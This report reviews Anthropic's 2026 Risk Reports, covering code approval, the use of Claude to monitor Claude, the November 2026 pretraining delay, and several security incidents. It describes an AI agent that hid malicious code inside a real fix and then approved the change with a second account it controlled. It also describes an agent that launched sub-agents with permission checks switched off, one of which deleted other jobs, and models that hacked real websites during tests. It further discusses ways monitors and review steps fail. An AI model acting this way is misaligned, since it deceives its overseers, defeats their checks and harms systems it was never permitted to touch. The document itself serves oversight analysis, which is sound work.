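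Few people can check what Anthropic redacts from its Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it previously promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance. It must commission an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't for the August report.

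### A second approver when AI writes the code

Anthropic's employees use Claude heavily to write code, so the person responsible for a change often didn't write it. The February report gives some evidence that people don't always check Claude's work carefully. Claude usually has to ask before running a command that an employee has not approved in advance, but Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Almost every command is harmless, so people stop being careful. Most users also let Claude make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

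Barrett and colleagues had warned about this habit of approving everything, and Anthropic has now observed it among its own staff. Those employees were checking their own assistant, so the finding does not apply directly to requests for the weights, which go to a colleague and are presumably much rarer. But it suggests that adding approvals is a poor way to control an AI system that takes thousands of small actions.

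Anthropic also checks new code before it enters the company's shared codebases. In April it said that people review this code, which includes most of the important code for infrastructure and model development but only some research code. A Claude model also looks for common errors, obvious security flaws and changes that do something other than their stated purpose. Mowshowitz inferred from the August report that people no longer do most internal code reviews, which differs from what Anthropic said in April.

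If he is right, much of the code has not been reviewed by a second person. A Claude reviewer can still catch mistakes and some deliberate attacks, but its review is less reassuring if the problem is in Claude itself. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. The same caution would apply when an AI system approves code written by another copy of itself.

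Anthropic also uses Claude to monitor what Claude does inside the company. In February, a supervising model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and after automatic filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. The filter therefore matters as much as the supervising model. In a small test reported in April, the filter discarded 95% of the flags and kept four of five planted attacks.

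An attack in July 2026 showed how an AI agent can act as its own second approver. The UK AI Security Institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI that had internet access and lacked some or all of their usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source project, then used another account it controlled to approve the change.

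The attack shows that requiring two accounts does not guarantee that two people are involved. It does not show that Anthropic's own approval system would fail, because the project was outside the company. Anthropic's rule for the weights offers more protection against this problem, because the employee asking for access must use a physical security key, which an agent cannot touch.

AI agents can also have legitimate access, as human insiders do. Anthropic said in April that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", and that this increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

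In one case disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm that. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such computers.

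### Other failures disclosed in 2026

According to the August report, the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and they used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights. The incident is mild evidence that the weights had separate protection, but it did not test whether a second employee would have refused a bad request.

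The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer failure, in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody saw a warning. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

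The filters stopped running with the same release for which Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. The failure was in safeguards against misuse rather than weight security, but it shows that an exception can disable a control for almost a year while the company believes the control is working.

Anthropic was also slow to notice that models had attacked real systems during its tests. The models had unintended internet access, and Mowshowitz mentions three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Representative Greg Casar's office noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

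*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes changes to how Anthropic contains and monitors its models. Anthropic later said it had also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These changes and the planned central records address the main weakness in the year's incidents, which was that Anthropic took weeks or months to discover what had happened.

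### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). Pretraining would start in January, and smaller-scale research would continue until then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

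Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training if a model showed warning signs before the company's security was ready. The 2026 policy largely leaves that decision to the company. Its delay in April shows that it will sometimes slow down without a binding rule and without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay may do more for Anthropic's own defences, since the central records of its AI development are due on 1 January, around the time pretraining is to begin.
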